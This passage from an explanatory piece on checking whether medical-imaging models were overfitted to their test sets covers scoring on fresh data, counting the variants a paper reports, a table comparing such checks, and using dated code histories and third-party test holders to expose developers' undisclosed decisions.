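The most general check is to score the finished model on data that nobody had when it was built. New X-rays from the same hospital, taken after the team published its fingerprint, can't have influenced the model. A lower score on them would suggest that the team had overfitted the old test set, however that happened. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 87%, the team needs about 1,800 images in each set, which is more than many teams expect. Using another hospital's images is often easier, but then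 the change of hospital could explain the drop. Fresh data also can't reveal that the team trained on the lung share, because a network trained to have a high lung share will usually have one on new images too.

Readers without code can still count the choices a paper reports. Shen and colleagues' tables mention eight network designs that use their attention maps. The main results for combined brain data show four designs for each pair of groups, and not always the same four. The best of the four distinguished healthy people from those with subjective decline with 76.0% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the best of eight rival methods. But results varied so much between folds that the standard error is about 10 points. If the four designs were equally good and their errors independent, the best would appear about 10 points better than it is. The true bias is probably smaller, since all the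 designs were tested on the same people. Shen and colleagues call these results preliminary, and one rival method did better than all four designs at distinguishing the two forms of decline. Few authors make their choices as easy to count as Rao and Callison-Burch did with their ten checkpoints.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the evaluation or return false scores | Feedback through the loss or reward, and automatic selection of models or outputs | Filtering before the run, shared components, developers' decisions |
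| Trace files and identifiers | Data filtering, shared components, overlap between patients | Scores that a person reads and acts on |
| Shuffle the labels | Use of test labels in training or selection | Use of the lung share, illegitimate features, developers' decisions |
| Score on fresh data | Overfitting to the old test set, including by developers | Training or selection for the measure itself, shared errors |
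| Count reported choices | Selection among the variants in the paper | Variants that the authors left out |

### The decisions that code can't show

None of these checks can show that someone changed the model because of a result they saw. The cropping in January would look like any other line in the program, and training would produce the same weights whether or not anyone had computed a lung share. Testing on fresh data would reveal any overfitting that resulted from the decision to crop, but not the reason for that decision.

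Dated records help a little. Software teams usually keep a history of every change to their code, which a reviewer can compare with a log of when each evaluation ran. If the team started cropping images two days after the first lung-share result, the reviewer has good reason to ask about it. Jayaraman's archived first version and the analysis plans that Alderete and colleagues froze can be used similarly. But a history can't show what the developers remembered from an earlier project or heard from a colleague about the results.

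It is safer to keep the results from the developers until the model is final. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in prediction contests an impartial third party holds the test data, while in most scientific work the researchers have the whole dataset from the start. A journal or another research group could act as the third party, run the finished model once and publish the result, whatever it is. The developers would then have no lung shares to react to, except those others had already published for similar networks.
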